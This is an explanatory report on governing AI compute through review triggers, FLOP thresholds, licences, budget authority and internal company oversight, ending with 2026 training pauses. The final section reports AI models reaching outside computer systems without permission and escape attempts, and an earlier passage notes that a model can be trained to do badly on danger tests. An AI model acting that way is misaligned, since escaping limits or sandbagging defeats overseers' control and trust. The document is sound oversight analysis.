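# Governing how much computing power AI projects receive: review boards, licences and monitoring

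## Why computing power is proposed as a point of control

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI systems. The word covers both the hardware and the work the hardware does. Engineers measure a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) and the size of a whole job in total floating-point operations (FLOP). One floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A training run is the computation that produces a model or trains it further, including the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after the first stage. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. At the frontier, training and inference both need clusters of thousands of AI chips, connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one task.

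Someone decides whether a project gets that much hardware. In most companies managers do, with an eye to cost and return. A number of proposals would also require the consent of a review board, which might be a committee of the company's own directors, a public authority or an international body. What such a board can achieve depends on which decision it reviews, because a project's compute comes from three separate ones:

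- The company commits money. It buys chips and builds data centres, or it signs a lease or a long contract with a cloud provider.
- Managers divide the resulting capacity among teams: so much for experiments, so much for the next model, so much for serving customers.
- A team starts a training run on its share.

Decisions about buying hardware and starting a training run can be years apart and made by different people. Most published designs give a board power over the training run, but few give it control of the hardware budget. If a board can only forbid a run, the company still has the chips when it makes its next request. Controlling only purchases would not let the board stop a run that fits on hardware the company already owns.

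### From chips to FLOP

Suppose a company puts 100,000 chips on one training run, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at 16-bit precision. The cluster's peak is then 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Real runs fall well short of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another, so take 40% utilisation. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, and the total comes to

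100,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ s ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The Biden administration's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. This cluster would pass that threshold after 29 days. A reviewer who knows only the number of chips can set an upper limit on the size of the run but cannot predict its actual size, because the developer chooses the utilisation and duration. The total also depends on numerical precision, since the same chip performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

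In September 2024 the record for a single site was a hundred thousand chips. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of AI data centres from outside, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. By late May 2026 the largest site it had observed, Meta's Prometheus, had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s. On the assumptions above, a single run using all of that computing power would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in under four days.

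A single AI project probably would not have all of a site's computing power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that a site can run many jobs at once or serve several users. In November 2026, the site with the most electrical power in that ranking is New Carlisle, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2, the site of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, follows at about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene is at about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The figures for the sites are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

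Spending has grown along with the sites. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Amazon accounts for about $220 billion of that and Microsoft for about $170 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The totals include non-AI projects, but most of the money is going to AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle*.

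### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for focusing on compute rather than data, algorithms or people: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few suppliers make it. The nineteen authors, five of them then at OpenAI, attached caveats to each property and differed considerably over which policies they favoured.

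Large clusters are hard to hide. The paper's example was an Amazon cluster of 20,000 chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts; the largest site now has about forty times that power. Outsiders routinely find such sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that tracks construction through satellite images and permits. But a builder could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, and even a visible one reveals little about the models inside it. Outsiders can learn about those only if the owner monitors the work and reports it. Training spread over many smaller sites would be harder to detect at all. The growth of the past two years has therefore made purchases of compute much easier to see from outside, but has not made individual training runs much easier to see.

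Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. A chip that is busy with one job is also unavailable for another. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because they cost almost nothing to copy. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Exclusion works better on training than on use, because a single copy of a finished model may need only a few dozen chips. Someone who steals the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can therefore run it without permission from the owner of a large cluster.

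Chips are easy to count, and each type has a known speed, memory and bandwidth. Nobody can measure a research team's talent in the same way. Sastry and colleagues distinguish hardware capacity from the compute that went into a given model, and note that methods for measuring that compute are not fully standard. They also treat training compute as only a rough proxy for what a model can do.

According to the paper, a few companies dominated the supply of advanced chips and cloud computing. TSMC of Taiwan had about 90% of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips in 2020, and ASML of the Netherlands was the only maker of the lithography machines that this manufacturing relies on. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. Three companies dominated cloud computing outside China. These shares date from 2020 to 2023, and the paper says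 that concentration could change. Controls might contribute to that change. Some critics of US export controls fear that they push China to develop its own chip supply chain.

### Three uses in policy

Sastry and colleagues sort the ways policymakers can use compute to govern AI into visibility, allocation and enforcement. They count governments, international coalitions and decision-makers at AI companies as policymakers, so the scheme covers a company's own board as well as a regulator.

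Visibility means knowing who is building what. Cloud providers and developers could report large jobs, chip makers could log sales in an international registry, and operators could monitor workloads while keeping their content private. However, a regulator that held all this information would be an attractive target for commercial and foreign spies.

Allocating computing power means influencing which AI systems get built, when and by whom. Governments already do this when they subsidise compute for academics or block chip exports to a rival. The paper describes allocation as a blunt tool, because it works only if someone can tell in advance which projects will be beneficial and which harmful, and because determined actors often find ways to evade it.

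Enforcement is the response to broken rules. Proposals include physical limits on how many chips can work together, hardware that an authority can restrict remotely, and a requirement that several parties consent before a risky run. Parts of these proposals still need basic research. To limit all three uses, Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing and use compute-based controls only for risks that justify acting in advance.

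A board that reviews funding is allocating resources, so it has to judge projects in advance, which is difficult. Its task is harder than that of a board that reviews computing runs, because it has to judge earlier.

### The argument for review at the moment of funding

The case for asking a board for approval before a company commits the money has three premises, which are not equally strong: more compute tends to bring more capability, the decision is large and discrete, and refusal costs less before the money is spent than after.

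The best-supported premise is that capability rises with compute. Researchers have found scaling laws, in which a language model's error in predicting the next word falls along a smooth curve as model size, data and training compute grow together. Developers have invested in this pattern. By a count that Sastry and colleagues cite, the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months for 13 years, growing some 350 million times. But scaling laws predict average error, and skill at a particular task can jump without warning. Researchers dispute how much of the jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring. A very large request for compute is therefore good evidence that a general-purpose model will be more capable than its predecessors, but poor evidence about which dangerous skills it will have. Any compute threshold for review is also complicated because better algorithms lower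 the compute that a given capability needs, and some narrow models are dangerous at small scale.

Sastry and colleagues think regulating the deployment of finished models is necessary but insufficient. Copies of a model need little hardware to run and are hard to find, especially after a theft. Some models could also cause harm far from where they are run, for example by producing a pathogen design that is easily shared. A model can cause harm even while its developer uses it only internally. These are reasons to act before or during training, but they do not by themselves favour regulating a project's total computing budget over regulating individual training runs.

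The decision to build a frontier data centre is large and discrete. The building costs tens of billions of dollars, on Epoch AI's figures, and someone has to approve it. A company's total budget fits that description less well, because it changes every quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tabulates the same four companies' spending plans for 2026: at least $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October, after Microsoft trimmed its figure because outside suppliers were late with capacity. The description hardly fits a single project at all, since its share can grow when managers move chips from one team to another, leaving no purchase for a board to review. A board with budget authority therefore needs some say over how the company divides its chips among projects, or it will miss much of what it is meant to catch.

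Refusing a project does cost less early on, but the cost rises when companies sign contracts, which can be before they spend any money. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) counted about $1.09 trillion that Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet had promised under leases that had not yet begun. Murugaboopathy, the story's reporter, warns that if demand disappoints, the companies could be left paying for capacity that is "difficult to shed". Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*, a report in an Emirati newspaper, puts the total above $3 trillion by adding purchase commitments, though this includes items such as content licences, and some of Meta's leases run for up to 30 years. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) adds that developers can borrow against these promises and build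 before the technology companies pay anything, though the parties could in theory renegotiate. To refuse a project while it is still cheap to do so, a review board has to see the contract before anyone signs it.

However, chips intended for a refused training run can still serve customers. Chittum reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. While that lasts, a company refused late loses the run and some time, but much less money than the cluster cost. If demand fell, every refusal would be expensive because the hardware would sit idle, and boards would face more pressure to approve runs.

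A board that reviews a project early has less information about it. When a company signs for a site that will open in 2028, the model it will train there does not yet exist, so there are no test results and the board cannot ask what the model does. It can still ask about security, the company's record and what the capacity is for. The lack of information about the model seems the strongest reason for not relying on a funding review alone.

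Companies could add a safety review to the process they already use to approve computing budgets. Finance staff, directors and investors examine these budgets for return on investment, and they can be severe. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* cites a Bank of America survey from November in which only 16% of fund managers wanted companies to raise capital spending.

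### Four kinds of control

Proposals differ mainly in what the authority can refuse. The company with 100,000 chips and a planned run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP is again an example.

Under a *duty to report*, the company must tell the authority about the run, but the authority cannot refuse it. Executive Order 14110 worked this way. It called for notice of the run and the results of safety tests, and it covered clusters with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second, which is exactly the capacity of this cluster.

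A *licence to train* requires a company to get permission before it starts the training run. If the authority refuses, the company still has its 100,000 chips and may use them for anything that needs no licence. Critics object that licensing protects incumbents, concentrates power and risks letting firms capture the regulator that supervises them.

A *cap* is a limit that nobody may exceed, whatever the merits of the project. It can apply to a run or to hardware. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP per run would stop this run on day 29. For hardware, Sastry and colleagues discuss a yearly quota on AI chip production, but note that it would raise prices, lead chipmakers to invest less in new capacity, and give the government no power to choose who gets the chips.

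*Budget authority* is the power to grant or refuse money or hardware. A board with this power could have refused the 100,000 chips or allowed half of them. The paper's closest equivalent is a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price, then resell them or lease time on them at a pace that depends on how well safety work is keeping up. In the paper's example, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months. At one review it fills 50% of every order and holds back the rest until at least the next review. The chips it holds could be used for less risky work to earn income. The scheme would need a great deal of public capital, its stock would lose value as newer chips arrived, and it would give a few officials a power over a whole technical field that, according to the paper, society rarely grants.

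Even a reserve on that scale would not affect existing hardware. A company that already had its 100,000 chips could start the run immediately unless a licence requirement or a cap prevented it.

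## Deciding which requests for compute need review

AI companies start new jobs on their chips all the time, and no board could examine every one. A board therefore needs a trigger, a rule that sends some requests to review and lets the rest go ahead. The trigger also determines whether the board hears about a project before the company buys hardware, before a training run, or only once a model exists.

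### Five possible triggers

| Trigger | Who can measure it | When they can know it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training FLOP | The developer; a cloud provider can check | Estimate before the run, total after it | Better algorithms, capability gained at inference, small specialised models |
| Multiple of the last model's effective compute | The developer, using its own test results | Forecast before the run, measurement during or after it | Abilities outside the chosen test |
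| Money spent | Finance staff and auditors | Before the company signs | Cheap runs, and runs on chips the company already owns |
| Installed cluster capacity | The owner, the chip seller, often outsiders | Before the purchase | The kind of work the chips do, and long runs on small clusters |
| Capability found in testing | The developer, or testers with access to the model | Once there is a model to test | Abilities the testers fail to bring out |

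*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) compares eleven metrics that a regulator might use and favours training FLOP as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before the run from the model's design and the amount of data. A common rule of thumb for language models is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. By that rule, a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cloud provider can check the total against its own records of chip use without seeing the model or the data.

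Effective compute adjusts the FLOP count for better algorithms. If a new model takes four times as many operations as the last one and its training methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute is twelve times as high. This follows capability more closely than raw FLOP does, but the efficiency estimate depends on the test used to measure it. A model's average prediction error changes smoothly with compute and is hard to manipulate, but it doesn't measure any particular danger. Scores on dangerous tasks measure danger more directly, but they can jump suddenly, and a developer can train a model to do badly on them. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now, but think it suits companies, which have the data to calculate it. California's legislature considered a version of it in an early draft of Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered any model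 likely to perform as well as a 10²⁶ FLOP model of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*.

The final bill, which the governor vetoed, covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler roughly estimated that 10²⁶ operations cost $70 million in 2024, assuming an optimistic rental rate, so a developer with cheap hardware could have exceeded the compute threshold but stayed below the cost threshold. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, recommend separate thresholds, either of which is enough to trigger the rule. Otherwise a developer can trade one for the other, since machine-generated data takes little money but a lot of compute, and human-written data the reverse. Spending is easy to audit, but the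 compute that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so a fixed dollar threshold exempts larger and larger runs.

Money and installed capacity suit a board with budget authority, because both apply to the purchase. But installed capacity is a poor guide to how much compute any single run uses. A cluster of 10,000 of the chips in the earlier example would have a tenth of the capacity that Executive Order 14110 made reportable, yet it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 290 days. A large cluster may be used only to serve customers. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists two relevant unsolved problems: defining which chip and cluster specifications matter for training, and classifying workloads.

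Testing is the closest measure of the harm a board is worried about, but it comes last, after the developer has used the compute. The board can still refuse further training or the next purchase. Tests also produce false negatives. Testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and a company can choose tests its model will pass.

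### What goes into the total

A FLOP threshold works only if all developers count the same kinds of training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, because scaling laws describe pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on selected data) usually took about 1% as much compute, and developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times. The 1% figure dates from early 2024, before companies began to release reasoning models, which they train with long runs of reinforcement learning. If a project now uses a third of its compute for reinforcement learning, a rule that counts only pre-training leaves out that third.

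Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They chose that level because fine-tuning produced a statistically detectable gain of about 2% in general performance once it reached 14.4%. The preamble to the EU's AI Act goes further and counts all work before release that is meant to make the model more capable, including synthetic data generation.

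Casper and colleagues want the broadest count, covering all the compute the developer uses on the way to the final system, including abandoned runs and data preparation. They would also count the training of any "teacher", a larger model whose outputs the developer uses to train a smaller one. This technique, called distillation, can make a project look very cheap. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted budget of $6 million. The developer made it partly by distilling a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the $6 million excludes R1's compute. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would let a developer leave out the teacher's compute, while draft guidelines from the European Commission would count it.

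Casper and colleagues make two exemptions from what counts towards the threshold. Developers need not count free, openly available models and data, unless they released them themselves shortly before the project began. They also need not count work that only reduces risk, such as removing child-abuse material from the data or testing for national-security dangers. If this work counted, a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to cut its safety tests. But many techniques make a model both safer and more capable, so the developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that auditors can check.

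A hypothetical project shows how much the rule matters. A company builds a mid-sized model with help from a larger one that it trained last year and never released.

| Work | FLOP (× 10²⁵) | Running total (× 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, the run that succeeded | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning | 2.6 | 8.6 |
| Synthetic data from an older model | 1.0 | 9.6 |
| Failed and abandoned runs | 1.5 | 11.1 |
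| Training the larger teacher model | 20.0 | 31.1 |

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10 in the table's units. The project escapes review if the company counts pre-training alone or adds just fine-tuning and synthetic data. Adding the failed runs takes it over the threshold, and adding the teacher then nearly triples the total. Pistillo and Villalobos instead recommend assuming that distillation has cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, which would count the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training as up to 6 × 10²⁶. The same project therefore comes out at 0.6 to 6 times the threshold, depending on the method.

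A developer can also lower the count by enlarging a model it has already trained and continuing training from there, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20–76% of the compute. At those rates, 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could train a model that would otherwise take between 7.5 × 10²⁵ and 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from scratch.

Counting failed runs seems clearly right, since developers learn from them and could otherwise relabel large experiments as failures. It is harder to decide whether to count the compute used to train a teacher model. If a board has already reviewed the teacher, adding its full compute to that of every small model distilled from it would send many minor projects to review. Casper and colleagues describe a similar problem with models that differ only slightly, and suggest that policymakers might regulate developers or whole families of models rather than individual models.

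A board with budget authority avoids much of this trouble, because failed runs, reinforcement learning and data generation all use up the chip time it has granted, whatever the company calls them. In the invented project, only the teacher model's training would go uncounted, because it used last year's budget.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Supporters of compute thresholds value them because regulators can apply them before training and because they affect few developers. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models that appeared to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, and no known model exceeded 10²⁶. A regulator can deal with that few developers, and all of them can afford the paperwork. But the number does not stay small, because training runs keep getting larger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold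 a year, a rate at which it grows tenfold in 17 months. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the largest run so far. That would keep the list short, but it would also exempt models of a size that the regulator thought worth reviewing a year earlier.

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, objected in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to build rules on. Heim and Koessler concede much of this and add that a model's capabilities are only a loose guide to the risk it poses. They reply that a threshold should only select projects for closer review. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses thresholds this way for contaminated sites, where a concentration above a set level leads to a full risk assessment rather than straight to a clean-up. This is a good answer for large models that turn out to be harmless, since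 review only delays them, but it does not help with small models that are dangerous. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and Heim and Koessler are unsure that a compute threshold makes sense for them. A board that worries about such tools needs a trigger based on their purpose or data.

Another objection is that developers can make a model more capable after training by using more compute at inference. The model can produce many answers and keep the best one, reason for longer, or work inside software that gives it tools and a memory. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier, both because of these methods and because developers can now compress capable models to run on consumer hardware. The EU and US thresholds and the British code of practice that Ansari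 examined impose no duties concerning inference.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer typically reduces the compute needed for training by a factor of about 100. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could then match one trained with 10²⁶. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times more compute for inference reduces training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. These are rough figures from experiments that were not designed to measure this trade-off. Every answer needs the extra compute, so the method is unattractive for a mass-market product. It could still be practical for someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as an attacker looking for a flaw in one piece of software.

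In 2024 Heim and Koessler replied that improvements after pre-training were equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute and were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They suggested that regulators lower the threshold by a factor of about ten as a safety margin. Their reply now looks weaker, because a tenfold margin does not cover the hundredfold saving that Pistillo and Villalobos describe.

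A board with budget authority can review heavy inference as well as training, because both need chips and the company has to ask the board for them. A board that can only forbid training runs gets no such request. Neither board can do much once customers run copies of the model on their own machines.

Regulators could also supervise inference directly. Ansari assesses twenty ways of doing so and finds that the technology behind fifteen of them is already in commercial use. But Ansari assumes that the company running the model cooperates, and none of the twenty would be adequate against a highly capable state.

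### How fast better algorithms erode a threshold

If algorithms improve by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁶ / *g*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. It will take 10²⁵ FLOP when *g*ᵗ = 10, which happens after

*t* = 1 / log₁₀ *g* years.

If training becomes three times more efficient each year, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls to a tenth in about 2.1 years. If it becomes six times more efficient each year, this takes about 1.3 years. A board that set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP to review every model of a certain ability would by then miss a developer who reached the same ability with 10²⁵ FLOP.

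Nobody knows *g* well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates that agree closely: Epoch AI's halving of the required compute every eight months, a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and about 3× a year based on the falling price of using open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2–6×. Other estimates are much further apart. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed the rate to model whether AI research could accelerate itself, and found that the sources differed by a factor of ten. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracks the least compute that developers needed to match earlier models between 2023 and 2025.

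| What the estimate covers | Source | Improvement per year | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP to become 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | Tadepalli, from earlier work | 1.1× | 26 years |
| Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | Tadepalli, from earlier work | 2.7× | 2.3 years |
| Price of using open models, adjusted for hardware | Tadepalli, from earlier work | 3.2× | 2.0 years |
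| Capability of frontier models | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 1.3 years |
| Models with the most efficient algorithms | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 9× | 1 year |
| Matching earlier models, post-training included | MIRI | 16–60× | 7–10 months |

The uncertainty in the sixfold estimate comes from how it was calculated. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. To estimate how much extra compute raises capability when the algorithms stay the same, they had only three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Frontier models improved by a further 0.297 units a year that compute did not explain. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives roughly 6. The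 exponential magnifies small errors, so the different Llama generations give central estimates from 4× to 20×, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50× a year.

A single yearly rate may also be the wrong way to describe progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain at 2023 levels of compute (on a logarithmic scale) to a single change, from an older network design to the transformer that today's language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help large runs far more than small ones, which is why the table's first row is so low. If progress comes in steps like these, a threshold could work for years and then become outdated within months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

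MIRI's figures are probably too high for this purpose, because newer models may owe part of their scores to training aimed at the tests, and some use more compute at inference. For planning, 3–6× a year seems reasonable, though the higher estimates are a reason to check often.

One remedy is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. A public authority that does this must regulate more and more small companies and university groups, which is also the main argument for raising the threshold instead. Heim and Koessler point out that the threshold need fall no faster than algorithms improve. It could fall more slowly if defences also improve, because a model of a given ability may then become less dangerous over time. A company's own board has an easier choice, since the only drawback of a lower threshold is having more of the company's projects to read.

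### Adding a capability trigger and a timetable

Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which projects get a closer look, and tests to decide what precautions those projects need. This would miss a capable model that never reaches the compute threshold. A board can include such models by letting either compute or capabilities trigger a review. The EU's AI Act similarly lets the Commission designate a model for its capabilities, whatever its compute.

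Suppose the company in the invented project counts 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and starts without review. If tests after pre-training show that the model can break into well-defended computer systems, the project goes to the board before reinforcement learning begins. A board with budget authority could instead respond to the same result by requiring its approval for the company's next cluster. Both approaches require testing models below the main threshold, which costs money. A second, lower threshold could limit that cost. For example, a project above 10²⁵ FLOP would have to run a short set of tests, and only a project above 10²⁶ FLOP would need a full review.

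The compute threshold also needs a revision date. Senate Bill 1047 would have kept its threshold fixed until January 2027, more than two years after the legislature passed the bill. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3× a year, it would have fallen about twelvefold in that time. Casper and colleagues suggest revising thresholds every three or six months, and Heim and Koessler would have regulators check them at least every couple of months. Over six months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.7 at 3× a year and 2.4 at 6×.

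A revision date does not guarantee a revision, because members may disagree about the evidence or put off the vote. To prevent this, a board could have the threshold halve every six months by default unless members vote to keep or raise it. That rate corresponds to a fourfold improvement each year, and those who want a higher threshold would have to argue for it.

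## Review inside the company: board committees, safety policies and paused training

A trigger is useful only if someone then has the power to refuse the project. The nearest candidates are the company's own staff and board members, who see contracts, budgets and test results that outsiders do not. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their own training in 2026, which provides some evidence of how far this power extends when a company uses it.

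### Who decides at present

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware law gives a company's directors authority over its whole business. A majority of the directors could refuse a data-centre lease, change how managers divide the chips, or forbid a training run. In practice, boards leave most of these decisions to executives.

The largest purchases of computing power appear in public documents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, disclosed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts all of Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. A committee given budget authority today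 would find a great deal of capacity already under contract.

Less information is available about how companies divide compute among teams. In a 2025 interview reported by Business Insider, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that senior executives split the chips between research and products, and that the chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share among projects. He described no role for board directors.

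Safety policies govern whether a large run may go ahead. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. Under the April 2025 version, the company's leadership makes the final decision on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse it. The policy also applies to training. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, so the framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

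### What the oversight bodies can refuse

OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. That September the company announced that the committee, along with the full board, would oversee model launches and could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, part of the company's restructuring, confirmed that the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Both documents concern releases, and neither expressly lets the committee refuse a training run or a chip order. Those would come before the committee only through its general oversight of safety practices.

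A committee that can only block releases acts late in a model's development. The incidents behind the 2026 pauses happened while companies were training and testing models, before there was a launch to block. Such a committee could still discourage a project, since a model is worth less if the company can use it only internally.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose independent trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and generally has no vote on other shareholder matters, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Nor does it manage daily operations, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. To stop a training run or change the hardware budget, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had appointed, or replace them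 with others who would order management to do so. A ninety-day run could be well advanced before the new directors voted.

The trust's position also depends on Anthropic's seven co-founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which he describes as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board does have a safety and risk committee. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

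Replacing people at the top can also fail after the vote. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Trustees who removed Anthropic's directors over a training run would face the same risk. A power to refuse one run or one purchase may be more useful than a power to replace the board, because it can be used without starting a fight over who controls the company.

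Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated mission and the people its conduct affects as well as shareholders' financial interests. According to NDTV Profit, the company warns investors in the filing that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Its legal form makes a decision to reject a project easier to defend, but does not require directors to review any particular project.

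### Anthropic's narrower promise to pause

A company can also commit in advance to pausing training. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models whenever it could not meet the safety standards those models required. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

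Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The argument has some force, but the new condition greatly weakens the old promise. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will seldom have the lead that would require it to stop, and its own managers judge how large that lead is.

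The old promise also had a weakness, because the company could rewrite the policy and did so. An outside board could hold a company to a policy only if the company needed the board's consent to change it.

### Compute promised to safety teams

Some promises concern how a company divides its compute rather than whether a training run may go ahead. OpenAI has come closer than any other leading company to putting a safety rule into its hardware budget. In July 2023 it announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by that date, over four years.

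In May 2024, less than a year after the promise, Sutskever and Leike left and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his group had at times struggled for compute. Fortune magazine reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything near the promised 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the safety team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk as the company added chips. Suppose a company with 50,000 chips pledges 20% of them, or 10,000, to its safety team. If its capacity doubles every year, after four years it has the equivalent of 800,000 chips, and the team's share is 1.25%. OpenAI's wording also left unclear whether the team would have its full allocation from the start or receive it gradually. A pledge that a board could enforce would need to define the share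 as a percentage of current capacity, specify which work counts as safety, and give someone outside research management the records of chip use.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's account of its summer pauses, estimates that its new monitoring system uses extra compute equal to about 20% of the inference it monitors. This 20% is used for monitoring rather than reserved for research, and it grows as the monitored inference grows. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to its newly secured environments first, which gave safety researchers priority over other teams while secure capacity was short.

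### The pauses of 2026

Both companies halted work after their models reached outside computer systems without permission. Anthropic had also frozen part of its training system before those incidents, and in the autumn it delayed a new model without citing any incident. Several of the halts concern reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score.

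| Pause | What stopped | What had to happen before work resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, about a month from April | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments | A rebuilt review process, and new certification of every repaired environment |
| OpenAI, two weeks in the summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Stronger, attack-tested research environments and wider monitoring |
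| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and tests to gather more evidence of alignment |
| Anthropic, several weeks in the summer | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | An automatic detector for attempts to escape; human review in some cases |
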